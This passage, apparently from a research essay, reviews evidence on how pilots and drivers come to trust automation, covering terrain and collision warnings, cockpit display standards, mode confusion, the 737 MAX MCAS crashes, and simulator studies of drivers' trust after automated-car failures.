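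Pilots still have to act on the warnings. A Honeywell spokesman told AOPA in 2007 that no aircraft with EGPWS had ever had a terrain accident. Two years later, a BAe 146 crashed at Wamena in Indonesia. The UK Civil Aviation Authority reported that the crew was believed to have switched off the enhanced functions and then deliberately ignored the basic warnings. It suspected that the crew in a 2008 crash in Ecuador had also ignored warnings.

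### When the satellite signal is false

Satellite receivers made terrain warnings more accurate, but they now also cause false ones. In spoofing, a transmitter imitates satellite signals and makes an aircraft's receiver calculate the wrong position. The Wall Street Journal (2024) described a Boeing 777 that was crossing Pakistan at 32,000 feet, far above any terrain, when its crew received an alert to pull up. The captain said it was concerning but not startling, because they were at cruising altitude.

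About 900 flights a day encounter GPS interference, according to a researcher quoted by KEYT, a US television station, though not all receive a false terrain warning. Some systems do not fully recover after the aircraft leaves the affected area. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS* (2025), a briefing from the international pilots' federation, says that the effects can appear even on a later flight and that pilots may lose trust in safety-critical systems.

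A fall in trust is feared but has not yet been measured. Doubting a terrain warning at 32,000 feet is good calibration, as is some extra caution about the equipment for the rest of that flight. The danger is that distrust spreads further. A crew used to cancelling the alarm at altitude may hesitate when it sounds on approach in cloud, where they cannot tell a false alarm from a real one in the seconds available.

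### Collision advisories that pilots do not follow

The airborne collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. If it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, descend, level off or keep to a safe vertical speed. The advisory is timed to give pilots five seconds to begin responding. Regulators around the world require the system on large passenger aircraft, but pilots appear to comply with its advisories much less often than with the genuine terrain warnings in the CAA's study.

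In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) used radar data from more than nine million flight hours in core European airspace. Advisories were rare, at about one per 6,600 flight hours. Eight seconds after the first advisory, only 38% were classed as followed and 34% as flown in the opposite direction. This seems to suggest that a third of pilots flew against their advisories.

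Most of the apparent reversals came from the method. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to climb at 1,500. The pilot waits the permitted five seconds and then pulls up at the standard rate, which changes vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still descending at 560 feet per minute, so it appears to be going the wrong way. It reaches the required climb only after about 12 seconds. Radar delays complicate this further, because the radar may detect an advisory up to three seconds after TCAS issues it.

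In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) therefore added a second method that allowed for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the pilot's reaction time and limits on acceleration. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the results for 1,176 advisories.

| | Original method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
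| Followed, at 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed, at 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction, at 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction, at 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

With the second method, the most alarming result almost disappears, but pilots still did not fully follow nearly half the advisories. Recordings from the aircraft would be more precise, but airlines rarely share them. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, earlier estimates of how often pilots failed to follow advisories ranged from 1% to 35%. This range suggests that the answer depends heavily on the source and the definition.

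An American study, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), used a more lenient test. It counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although TCAS advisories call for 1,500. It cites an earlier radar study that found compliance of 41% with climb advisories and 59% with descend advisories. Its own data covered 80,955 encounters near large US airports between 2008 and 2016.

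| Climb and descend advisories | Compliance |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 56% |
| Outside parallel approaches | 62% |
| On approach to parallel runways | 45% |
| Advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction | 29% |
| Parallel approach and reversal together | 7% |

This test can also overstate compliance, because an aircraft already descending at 500 feet per minute passes a "descend" advisory even if the pilot does nothing. But a range from 7% to 62% cannot reflect a single level of trust in TCAS, and pilots seem to decide according to the situation. On parallel approaches, they can often see the other aircraft and know it is heading for its own runway, while a climb would force them to abandon the landing. US rules allow them not to respond if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by eye and can keep safely apart, or if they believe responding would be dangerous.

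Many advisories also arise when nothing has gone wrong. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 advisories from five US terminal areas. About two-thirds involved aircraft separated vertically by 500 feet, which is normal and legal between aircraft flying on instruments and those flying visually. The system's vertical threshold is at least 600 feet, so a more accurate sensor would not remove these alerts, which are nuisance alerts rather than false ones. Bateman proposed giving TCAS the other aircraft's intended flight path instead. That would also help when two aircraft climb or descend towards each other but both plan to level off safely, which is another common case.

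Nuisance alerts do not fully explain the low compliance. Most advisories at normal separation asked for little or no change of path, but the US compliance figures cover only climbs and descents. A pilot's decision not to follow an advisory can also be understandable but still unsafe. The pilot may be watching the wrong aircraft and has only seconds to find out. Michalski and Drozdowski found that following an advisory increased the vertical distance between the aircraft. In Londner and Moss's simulations of dangerous encounters, their model predicted below-average compliance in cases where responding would have helped most.

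The pilots in these studies were not asked whether they trusted TCAS. The radar would record the same path for a pilot who distrusts the system, one who is slow to respond, and one who trusts its measurements but thinks its instruction doesn't suit a parallel approach.

### An F-16 that recovers by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force installed on F-16 fighters, comes closer to a test of stated trust. When the system calculates that a crash is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It can therefore save a pilot who has lost consciousness or mistaken which way is up, and whom a warning might not help. Pilots can switch the system off, so whether it can help depends partly on their trust.

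The designers ranked three principles, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. The order seems sensible because a system that interfered with missions might be switched off most of the time. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers found out what pilots would consider a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The rating helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

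The developers used these flights to define a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment pilots stop considering a recovery premature and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. If the budget is two seconds, a system that acts five seconds before that last moment will annoy pilots on many safe passes, but one that acts one second before it will not. An automatic system can wait this long because it doesn't need time for a person to react. A warning has to come earlier, when more of the flights that trigger it would have turned out safely anyway.

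Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its record in testing, the familiar recovery manoeuvre, and two chevrons on the display that moved towards each other as an automatic recovery approached. The system had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command.

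The interviews are the most direct evidence that fewer needless interventions raise trust, because the pilots gave this as a reason. But there were only 15 pilots, test pilots are unusually knowledgeable, and no comparable group used a version with more false alarms. The pilots also experienced the low nuisance rate, the reliability and the chevrons together, so we can't tell from the interviews how much each contributed.

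Operational pilots gave similar reasons. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, though they kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. Reports of lives saved informed that trust, so pilots could learn from the system's record without being rescued themselves. Interviews can show that pilots have sensible reasons for their trust, but they are less suited to showing that pilots trust the system by exactly the right amount.

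Both studies raised the concern that the chevrons, which help pilots anticipate a recovery, could also encourage them to fly closer to the ground than before. The system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. If it achieves that, pilots would have to get into such situations about 50 times as often to cancel out the benefit.

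## Did standard cockpit displays make automation easier to understand and trust?

A more accurate sensor helps only if pilots recognise its alerts and know how to respond. Since the 1970s, regulators and manufacturers have made alerts look and sound more alike across airliners. Many people assume that this raised pilots' trust. Standard displays might also help pilots recognise urgent messages or understand what the automation is doing, and a display can achieve one of these without the others.

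### What the standards cover

A US rule from 1977 required red for warning lights and amber for caution lights. The current US rule on crew alerting, section 25.1322 of the airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes, dates from 2010. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a closely matching rule under the same number, and both rules rank alerts by urgency.

| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour |
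|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and act at once | Red |
| Caution | Notice at once and act afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps act later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach pilots through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. They may use red and amber only sparingly for anything other than alerts, so that the colours keep their meaning. Urgent spoken instructions use set phrases, such as "Pull up" for terrain.

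Another pair of matching European and US rules, both numbered 25.1302, covers the equipment that crews operate. Its controls and information must be clear, and any behaviour that matters to the flight must be predictable and unambiguous. Pilots must be able to intervene, and the design must help them manage foreseeable mistakes as far as practicable. Europe adopted its version in 2007 and the United States in 2013, decades after the first electronic cockpits.

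Autopilot rules require manufacturers to show the current mode, any mode waiting to engage, and any change of mode. The position of a switch is not enough to meet this requirement. Airliners show modes on the flight mode annunciator, a set of labels in a fixed place near the artificial horizon in front of each pilot.

The mode labels have a fixed place on the display, but the modes themselves differ between aircraft. A mode that climbs at a chosen speed is "level change" on a Boeing 737, "flight level change" on a 757 and "open climb" on an Airbus. The conditions for switching from one mode to another also vary. Pilots who change aircraft know where to look and what red means, but they still have to learn much of the logic behind the labels.

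### What pilots said about the first electronic cockpits

The Boeing 757 was among the first airliners to combine electronic displays with a flight management system, a computer that can guide the aircraft along a programmed route. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) followed 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

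Even after more than a year on the 757, about 55% of pilots agreed that its automation sometimes surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots and asked for examples. They sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies.

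| Pilots who agreed | All 135 | No earlier electronic cockpit (104) | Earlier electronic cockpit (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation still surprises me | 67% | 72% | 42% |
| There are modes or features I don't understand | 45% | 54% | 11% |

Pilots who had flown another electronic cockpit reported far fewer gaps in their understanding, which suggests that some knowledge carries over between aircraft. But only 19 pilots had this experience, and pilots with many surprises to report may have been more likely to reply. The survey also doesn't show how much similar displays helped, as opposed to earlier experience with any automation of this kind.

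The examples contain better evidence for standardisation. The airline used three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and each required a different format for some entries. Pilots sent in 54 reports of trouble entering data, many about entries the computer rejected because of these differences. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format. They were often short of time, and the problem sometimes contributed to flying at the wrong altitude. A single format would have removed that source of confusion, whether or not it affected trust.

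Other problems came from the automation's logic. The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer manages climbs and descents. Pilots had trouble picturing the path it had calculated, so they could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed without a command from the pilot.

### How a missed mode change becomes a surprise

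Suppose a pilot tells the autopilot to climb at 2,500 feet per minute, using vertical speed mode on a 737-300. A surprise can develop as follows:

1. As the aircraft climbs, the engines can no longer sustain both that rate and the chosen airspeed, so the aircraft slows down.
2. To protect the airspeed, the autopilot switches itself to level change mode, which allows the rate of climb to vary.
3. The mode label changes, but the pilot has touched nothing and has no reason to look at it.
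4. The rate of climb drops sharply. The pilot still expects 2,500 feet per minute and cannot explain the difference.
5. The pilot has to work out which mode is active before choosing a correction. A correction that suited the old mode may not work in the new one.

A display can break this chain at the third step by making the pilot notice the new label. Boeing's displays briefly draw a green box around a label after it changes. But Boeing researchers quoted by Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2004 that pilots still didn't notice 30% to 40% of mode changes on the display. Most of these misses probably do no harm, because pilots often know that a change is coming and don't need the label. The share of changes that surprise pilots must therefore be lower.

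Pilots need to know what the label implies as well as notice it. Sarter and Woods tested this with 20 airline pilots, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300 and six about to finish their training for it. Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training device with working cockpit displays. The researchers built the flight around problems that pilots had reported, and asked questions during quiet periods.

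Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about what the automation would do next.

| Question or task | Pilots who gave the full answer, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle when abandoning take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both main throttle labels during take-off | 5 |
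| Recall the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode after it has locked on to the landing signals | 3 |

The take-off question shows why such gaps matter. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the levers towards take-off power. If pilots pull the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, the levers may move forward again while the pilots are trying to stop. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, although three remembered it when prompted. Pilots rarely abandon a take-off, so years of normal flights would not have exposed the mistake.

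In another test, the experimenters removed the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the corresponding symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the instrument. Sarter and Woods concluded that making something disappear is a poor way to signal a fault.

These failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They also did not compare electronic displays with older instruments or ask about trust. But the results show that pilots can operate a system smoothly every day without knowing how it behaves at its limits. Sarter and Woods add that people may overestimate their understanding, especially when a device gives little feedback. Such pilots would have good reason to trust the automation on routine flights, but little warning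 that they should not extend that trust to unusual ones.

Displays that look alike can also hide a difference between modes. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the two displays looked very similar, which made the error easier to miss. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means descending at just under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would lose height nearly four times as fast as intended.

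Better labels cannot remove all the difficulty if the automation's logic is hard to learn. Gawron reports that Sanjay Vakil and John Hansman counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing aircraft. Mode changes had extremely high counts, and were also what pilots found troublesome in a survey of 93. In 2013, a US working group on flight-deck automation found that pilots were still confusing autopilot modes and sometimes relied too much on automated systems.

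### Two changes to collision advisories

Researchers can study the effects of display changes more closely with the collision avoidance system, TCAS, because they can check whether pilots move the right way. In the 1980s, its instructions appeared as an arc of red lights around the vertical speed indicator. Pilots had to keep the needle out of the red, which marked dangerous climb or descent rates, but the display did not show a target rate.

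*Human Factors Aspects of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Tuttell, 1988) compared this with two alternatives, one that added a green arc to aim for and one that showed only the green arc. The 36 volunteers, three-quarters of them from military backgrounds, saw each version about 28 times on a computer. They moved a mouse backward to climb or forward to descend, and left it still if no action was needed.

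| | Red only | Red and green | Green only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in about 1,000 displays | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| Average reaction time | 1.19 s | 1.00 s | 0.95 s |
| Pilots who rated it most effective | 3 | 19 | 14 |

In seven of the 27 errors with the red display, pilots moved when they only needed to stay as they were. No pilot made this mistake with either display that had green lights. Pilots responded slightly faster with the green-only display than with the combined one, but they made fewer errors with the combined one. Avoiding errors matters more than speed when a wrong move can send one aircraft towards another.

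More practice might have reduced this advantage, since reaction times with the red display improved most between the first and second sets of trials. The needle also did not respond to the mouse, so the test could not measure whether pilots would reach the right vertical speed or overshoot it. The results are still good evidence that a clearer target made the instruction easier to understand. The pilots' preferences do not measure trust, because the pilots rated the display rather than the reliability of the advice.

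An earlier simulation that Tuttell analysed suggests how a useful display can encourage too much reliance. Eight airline crews flew a Boeing 727 simulator with a map of nearby traffic. The researchers told them to use the map to look for other aircraft, and to manoeuvre only when TCAS gave them an instruction. Crews still changed course, height or rate of descent 14 times based on the map. These manoeuvres worked, and Tuttell thought the pilots were gaining confidence in the system during the simulation. But the crews were using the map in a way its designers had not intended, and 14 successes do not show that this was safe.

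In version 7.0 of TCAS, the wording of one spoken instruction caused a different problem. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly. The display showed whether the limit was 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute, but the words gave neither the direction nor the size of the change. In *TCAS RA not Followed*, a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Blajev (2017) reports many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead.

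Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute towards another flying level 1,000 feet above. It would reach the other's height in 30 seconds. Slowing the climb to 500 feet per minute, as instructed, would extend that to two minutes, but mistakenly increasing it to 3,000 feet per minute would cut it to 20 seconds. This instruction accounted for up to two-thirds of all advisories, so its ambiguity was a serious problem.

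Version 7.1 replaced the old advisory with "Level off, level off". Pilots already know how to level off, and the new instruction always means a vertical speed of zero. It also addressed another fault of the old advisory, which let some pilots continue slowly through the altitude air traffic control had assigned them and trigger advisories for other aircraft. Because the designers changed both the manoeuvre and the wording, either could explain a better response.

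There is little evidence on how much responses improved. Blajev cites European data from 2011 in which 35% of en-route advisories were not followed correctly. In 21% of cases the vertical speed was wrong, in 11% the pilot did not react, and in 3% the pilot went the opposite way. The refined radar analysis by Michalski and Drozdowski later put opposite responses at 1%. The lower figure may not mean that responses improved, because the studies used different methods and neither figure separates responses to the reworded instruction from responses to other advisories.

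Blajev also surveyed pilots and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. The type of advisory made no significant difference to whether pilots said they had followed it. This is weak evidence against the new wording, because pilots who misunderstood "adjust" and sped up would probably have believed they were following the instruction. Their answers also covered five years in which European airlines were still replacing the old version. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, still warns pilots who use older equipment that the "adjust" wording is easy to misread.

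### The Boeing 737 MAX

Familiar displays cannot make automation understandable if the manual leaves part of it out. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, but left it out of the manual.

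The aircraft had two sensors for measuring this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly when nothing was wrong with the aircraft's path. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

That was a design fault, and pilots would have faced it however much they knew. The lack of disclosure was a separate failure. *The Evolution of AI on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and Halawi, 2023) notes that the initial training manual did not describe MCAS. In terms of the five steps above, the Lion Air crew had no mode label to notice and no mental model that could explain why the nose went down.

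A software error also left an alert for disagreement between the two sensors inactive on aircraft without an optional gauge, although Boeing had intended the alert to be standard. With the alert, pilots would have had a sign of the faulty reading, but no indication that the reading could move the tail and push the nose down.

After the Lion Air accident, Boeing gave pilots a procedure for a false sensor reading, but the Ethiopian crew in the second crash still could not recover the aircraft. The second crash shows that telling pilots about a dangerous design is a poor substitute for correcting it. It does not rule out that knowledge helps, since a written procedure is much less than full training. Boeing later made MCAS depend on both sensors and gave pilots more power to override it. According to Miller and colleagues, the return to service also required extensive training on the system.

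The crashes presumably reduced pilots' trust in MCAS, in the whole aircraft or in Boeing's willingness to describe what it had built. The last concerns what Lee and See call purpose. Better sensor logic would give pilots grounds to trust MCAS again, but might not restore their trust in Boeing.

Miller and colleagues argue that the accidents created distrust, but they do not measure it. Their survey included 42 pilots by July 2023 and asked about AI in aviation generally, not about the MAX. Trust was positive overall but lower when questions concerned respondents' personal involvement. Without answers from before the crashes or questions about the aircraft, the survey cannot show how far trust fell or whether it recovered.

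### Comfort without understanding

The best evidence on how pilots' attitudes developed comes from a 1998 survey, almost ten years after Wiener's report. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward analysed replies from 562 pilots who flew the Boeing 757 and 767 for a large US airline. The pilots' answers closely resembled those Wiener had collected at other airlines but were slightly more positive. On average, they agreed that automation helped them do their job and that it still surprised them.

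Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and were more comfortable with the automation. Total flying hours did not show the same pattern. This suggests that pilots became comfortable by using the automation, although the survey did not follow the same pilots over time.

Hutchins and colleagues also found a pattern of answers they called "magic". Some pilots felt that automation kept them ahead of the aircraft, but it surprised them and they did not understand all its modes. In interviews, pilots also used the word "magic" for automation that worked without their knowing why. The pattern was weaker among pilots with more experience of automated aircraft. For pilots who think this way, a smooth display and a good record could support trust while leaving them unable to predict a failure.

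Pilots often cite reliability when they explain their trust in automation. AeroSafety World (2010) reported that trust came up in about 16% of 105 comments from airline pilots, and named perceived reliability as a principal influence on trust. One pilot wrote, "I use automation but I don't trust it." In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener found that the equipment worked "as advertised", but many pilots worried that it might make them complacent.

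The evidence that standard displays improved recognition is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raised trust. Colours and set phrases can make an urgent instruction easier to follow, as Tuttell's experiment showed for the green arc. Pilots' understanding of modes improved less, since they kept confusing one mode with another long after the labels had a fixed place. None of these studies compared pilots' trust ratings before and after a display became standard, or gave similar pilots standard and non-standard displays for the same automation. Airlines also introduced electronic displays together with new autopilots, aircraft and training, so even a clear rise in trust during those years would not have shown that the displays caused it.

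## Does experience correct drivers' trust when failures are rare?

Airlines train their pilots, but most drivers have to learn from experience how far to trust their car's automation. How much they can learn depends on how often the automation fails.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car's automation has the same chance, p, of failing on every trip. The chance of making n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

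(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A commuter who makes 500 trips in a year without a failure can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 500, or about 1 in 167. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 failure-free trips, or 600 years of commuting.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 500 trips | Chance of no failure in 2,500 trips |
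|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% |

After a year without failures, a driver can rule out the worst of these cars but can hardly tell the others apart. Suppose she begins by thinking that failure rates of 1 in 1,000 trips and 1 in 100,000 trips are equally likely. After 500 trips without a failure, she should put the chance that she has the safer car at only 62%. If her trust depends mainly on recent performance, as in Lee and Moray's equation, it will be equally high in either car.

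Drivers' trust can therefore match their experience and still be too high. If a million people drive the car that fails once in 1,000 trips, about 606,000 of them will see no failure in their first 500 trips. The other 394,000 will see at least one, which makes the car look at least twice as unreliable as it is. The average failure rate across all million drivers is still correct. Each driver's first failure also comes after a run of trips without one, when trust based on that record is highest.

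Even a driver who knew the exact failure rate would have to consider how bad a failure could be. Suppose a failure while the driver isn't watching the road is 50,000 times as bad as the tedium of watching it for one trip. If the car fails once in 1,000 trips, looking away is on average 50 times as bad as watching, even though the car is 99.9% reliable.

The calculation also assumes that future trips will resemble past ones. A driver learns little about how the car handles snow from five hundred trips in dry weather. If the car has never come across a stationary vehicle in its lane, then n is zero for that hazard, and the clean record is no evidence that the car can handle it.

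### Telling drivers what to expect

Drivers can learn from a good description of a system what would otherwise take them many years to learn. In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested how descriptions combine with experience of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and a set distance from the car ahead. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a correct description that covered all the system's possible failures. Another read an idealised description that left the failures out. The third read a description that also included failures that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

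Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that drivers who began with a wrong or incomplete mental model came to understand the system realistically. An idealised description of the system raised trust only at the start. Trust declined steadily as drivers ran into limitations they hadn't been told about. The more effort they needed to correct their mental model, the less they trusted the system.

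Experience corrected the optimistic description because the limitations appeared during the three drives. If a limitation appeared only once in 1,000 trips, 99.7% of drivers would complete three trips without meeting it, and the optimistic description would still look accurate. Drivers also learned to disregard warnings about failures that never occurred. They were right to do so in this experiment, but a few drives are not enough to distinguish a false warning from a true warning about a rare failure.

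Researchers in Ulm, Germany, measured trust at shorter intervals in two simulator experiments. In one, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time the car had overtaken another vehicle. An early take-over request lowered average trust from 5.5 to 5.3, but trust was back at 5.5 by the next rating. Sixteen participants later experienced a malfunction, in which the car signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

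The other experiment had 47 participants. Before the main drive, the researchers told about half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. This group also practised handling a malfunction.

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
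| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, no warning | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, warning | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Second experiment, no malfunction, no warning | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |

Drivers who had received no warning lost about half a point of trust after a malfunction, but regained nearly all of it by the next rating. By the end of the drive, they trusted the car about as much as people who had seen no malfunction. Drivers who had received the warning hardly lost any trust, which is reasonable because the malfunction gave them little new information. The warning itself had not significantly lowered their trust before the drive.

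The evidence for the warning's effect is weak, because the two groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people and the researchers did not directly compare how much trust fell in each. The effect could also have come from the practice rather than the explanation. The malfunction was also mild, with the car stopping safely by itself, so a driver could reasonably have become more confident that the car would handle problems.

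At the end of the first experiment, another take-over request lowered trust again, and it had not recovered by the final rating. Among people who had seen no malfunction, trust fell from 5.7 to 5.0. The researchers could not say whether repeated requests do lasting damage to trust or whether drivers needed more time to regain it.

Jieun Lee, who studied both partly automated driving and the simulated dairy, also concluded that error-free operation restores trust after a fault. She suggested that users care more about whether a failure puts them at serious risk than about its type.

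### Losing trust and regaining it within one drive

Nikolai Ebinger, Norah Neuhuber and Bettina Kubicek tracked this process more closely in *How Can I Trust You?*. Their 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. Each made three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes in a Level 3 car, with YouTube videos to watch on a tablet. The researchers did not describe the system's limits to participants, and asked them eight times during each drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?"

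The low-risk drive took place in sunshine and the car performed well. The high-risk drive took place in heavy rain, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove, although everyone received the full amount. The effect sizes below give each difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

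| | Low risk | High risk | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.13 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

Drivers also relied on the car less when the risk was higher. Everyone did the low-risk drive first, but the researchers point out that practice usually raises trust, so this order probably made the drop smaller. The small swerves were signs of poorer performance, so drivers may have been reacting partly to the car rather than to the weather or the money at stake.

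In the third drive, the car failed twice, each time swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The failures came near the start for half the participants and near the end for the other half. The researchers used the early-failure group to study recovery.

Trust fell significantly after the first failure. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, trust was already rising again, and it recovered fully over the next two ratings. Drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, but they soon returned to the video, and by the end of the drive they were not monitoring significantly more than at the beginning. The time of measurement accounted for about a third of the variation in trust (a generalised eta squared of 0.33) and about a fifth of the variation in monitoring (0.19).

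The researchers had expected early failures to reduce trust more than late ones, because new drivers would understand the system less well. But trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by anything from 19 percentage points more than an early one to 12 points less.

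If the fault had really gone, full recovery of trust would show good calibration with high temporal specificity. Ebinger and his colleagues also argue that when trust recovers slowly, drivers lose the benefits of automation while they hesitate to use it. They recommend helping drivers recalibrate their trust after a failure.

But the drivers had no explanation for the swerves, no evidence of a repair, and only about 11 minutes of normal driving after the second failure. A car that swerved at random, on average twice every 15 minutes, would have about a 23% chance of going 11 minutes without swerving. A good driver would not rule out another swerve on that evidence, and would have reason to keep watching more closely than before.

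The drivers' return to the video is more worrying than their ratings, which alone do not show that they ended up trusting the car too much. Level 3 allows drivers to look away, but these drivers had seen the car leave its lane twice without a take-over request.

### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car to act

In that simulator, drivers could easily see that the car was failing. It is harder to notice in time that a car is not going to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied this with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. The test car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to supervise it.

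The test car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes. The lead vehicle then swerved out of the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. In the first experiment, with 30 drivers, the test car braked by itself. The other 76 drivers had to steer or brake to avoid a collision.

These 76 drivers knew more about the car than most owners would. Sixteen had read instructions that stressed its limitations and their duty to intervene. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, including videos, which explained that the car would not detect objects in the road. All 76 also received reminders when they looked away for too long. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but did not have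 to.

Many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One explained that it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". That was true, but for half an hour the car had only followed another vehicle on an otherwise empty track. The driver had not seen whether it would avoid an obstacle such as a rubbish bag.

An earlier failure did not correct this expectation. Halfway through their drive, the 16 drivers with written instructions had seen the car drift into the next lane. Six of them did nothing, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may have regained their trust within 15 minutes, or that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare them for another. Drivers who waited during the drift may even have learned to expect the car to correct its own mistakes.

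*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined the responses of the same 76 drivers in more detail. After the event, the drivers had rated how far they trusted the car to handle it. Forty-six reported high trust, 26 low trust and four a level in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

Drivers with high and low trust noticed the obstacle at about the same time. The median high-trust driver showed surprise 7.6 seconds before reaching it, and the median low-trust driver 7.3 seconds before. But high-trust drivers began steering only 1.1 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds. High-trust drivers seem to have seen the danger but waited for the car to deal with it.

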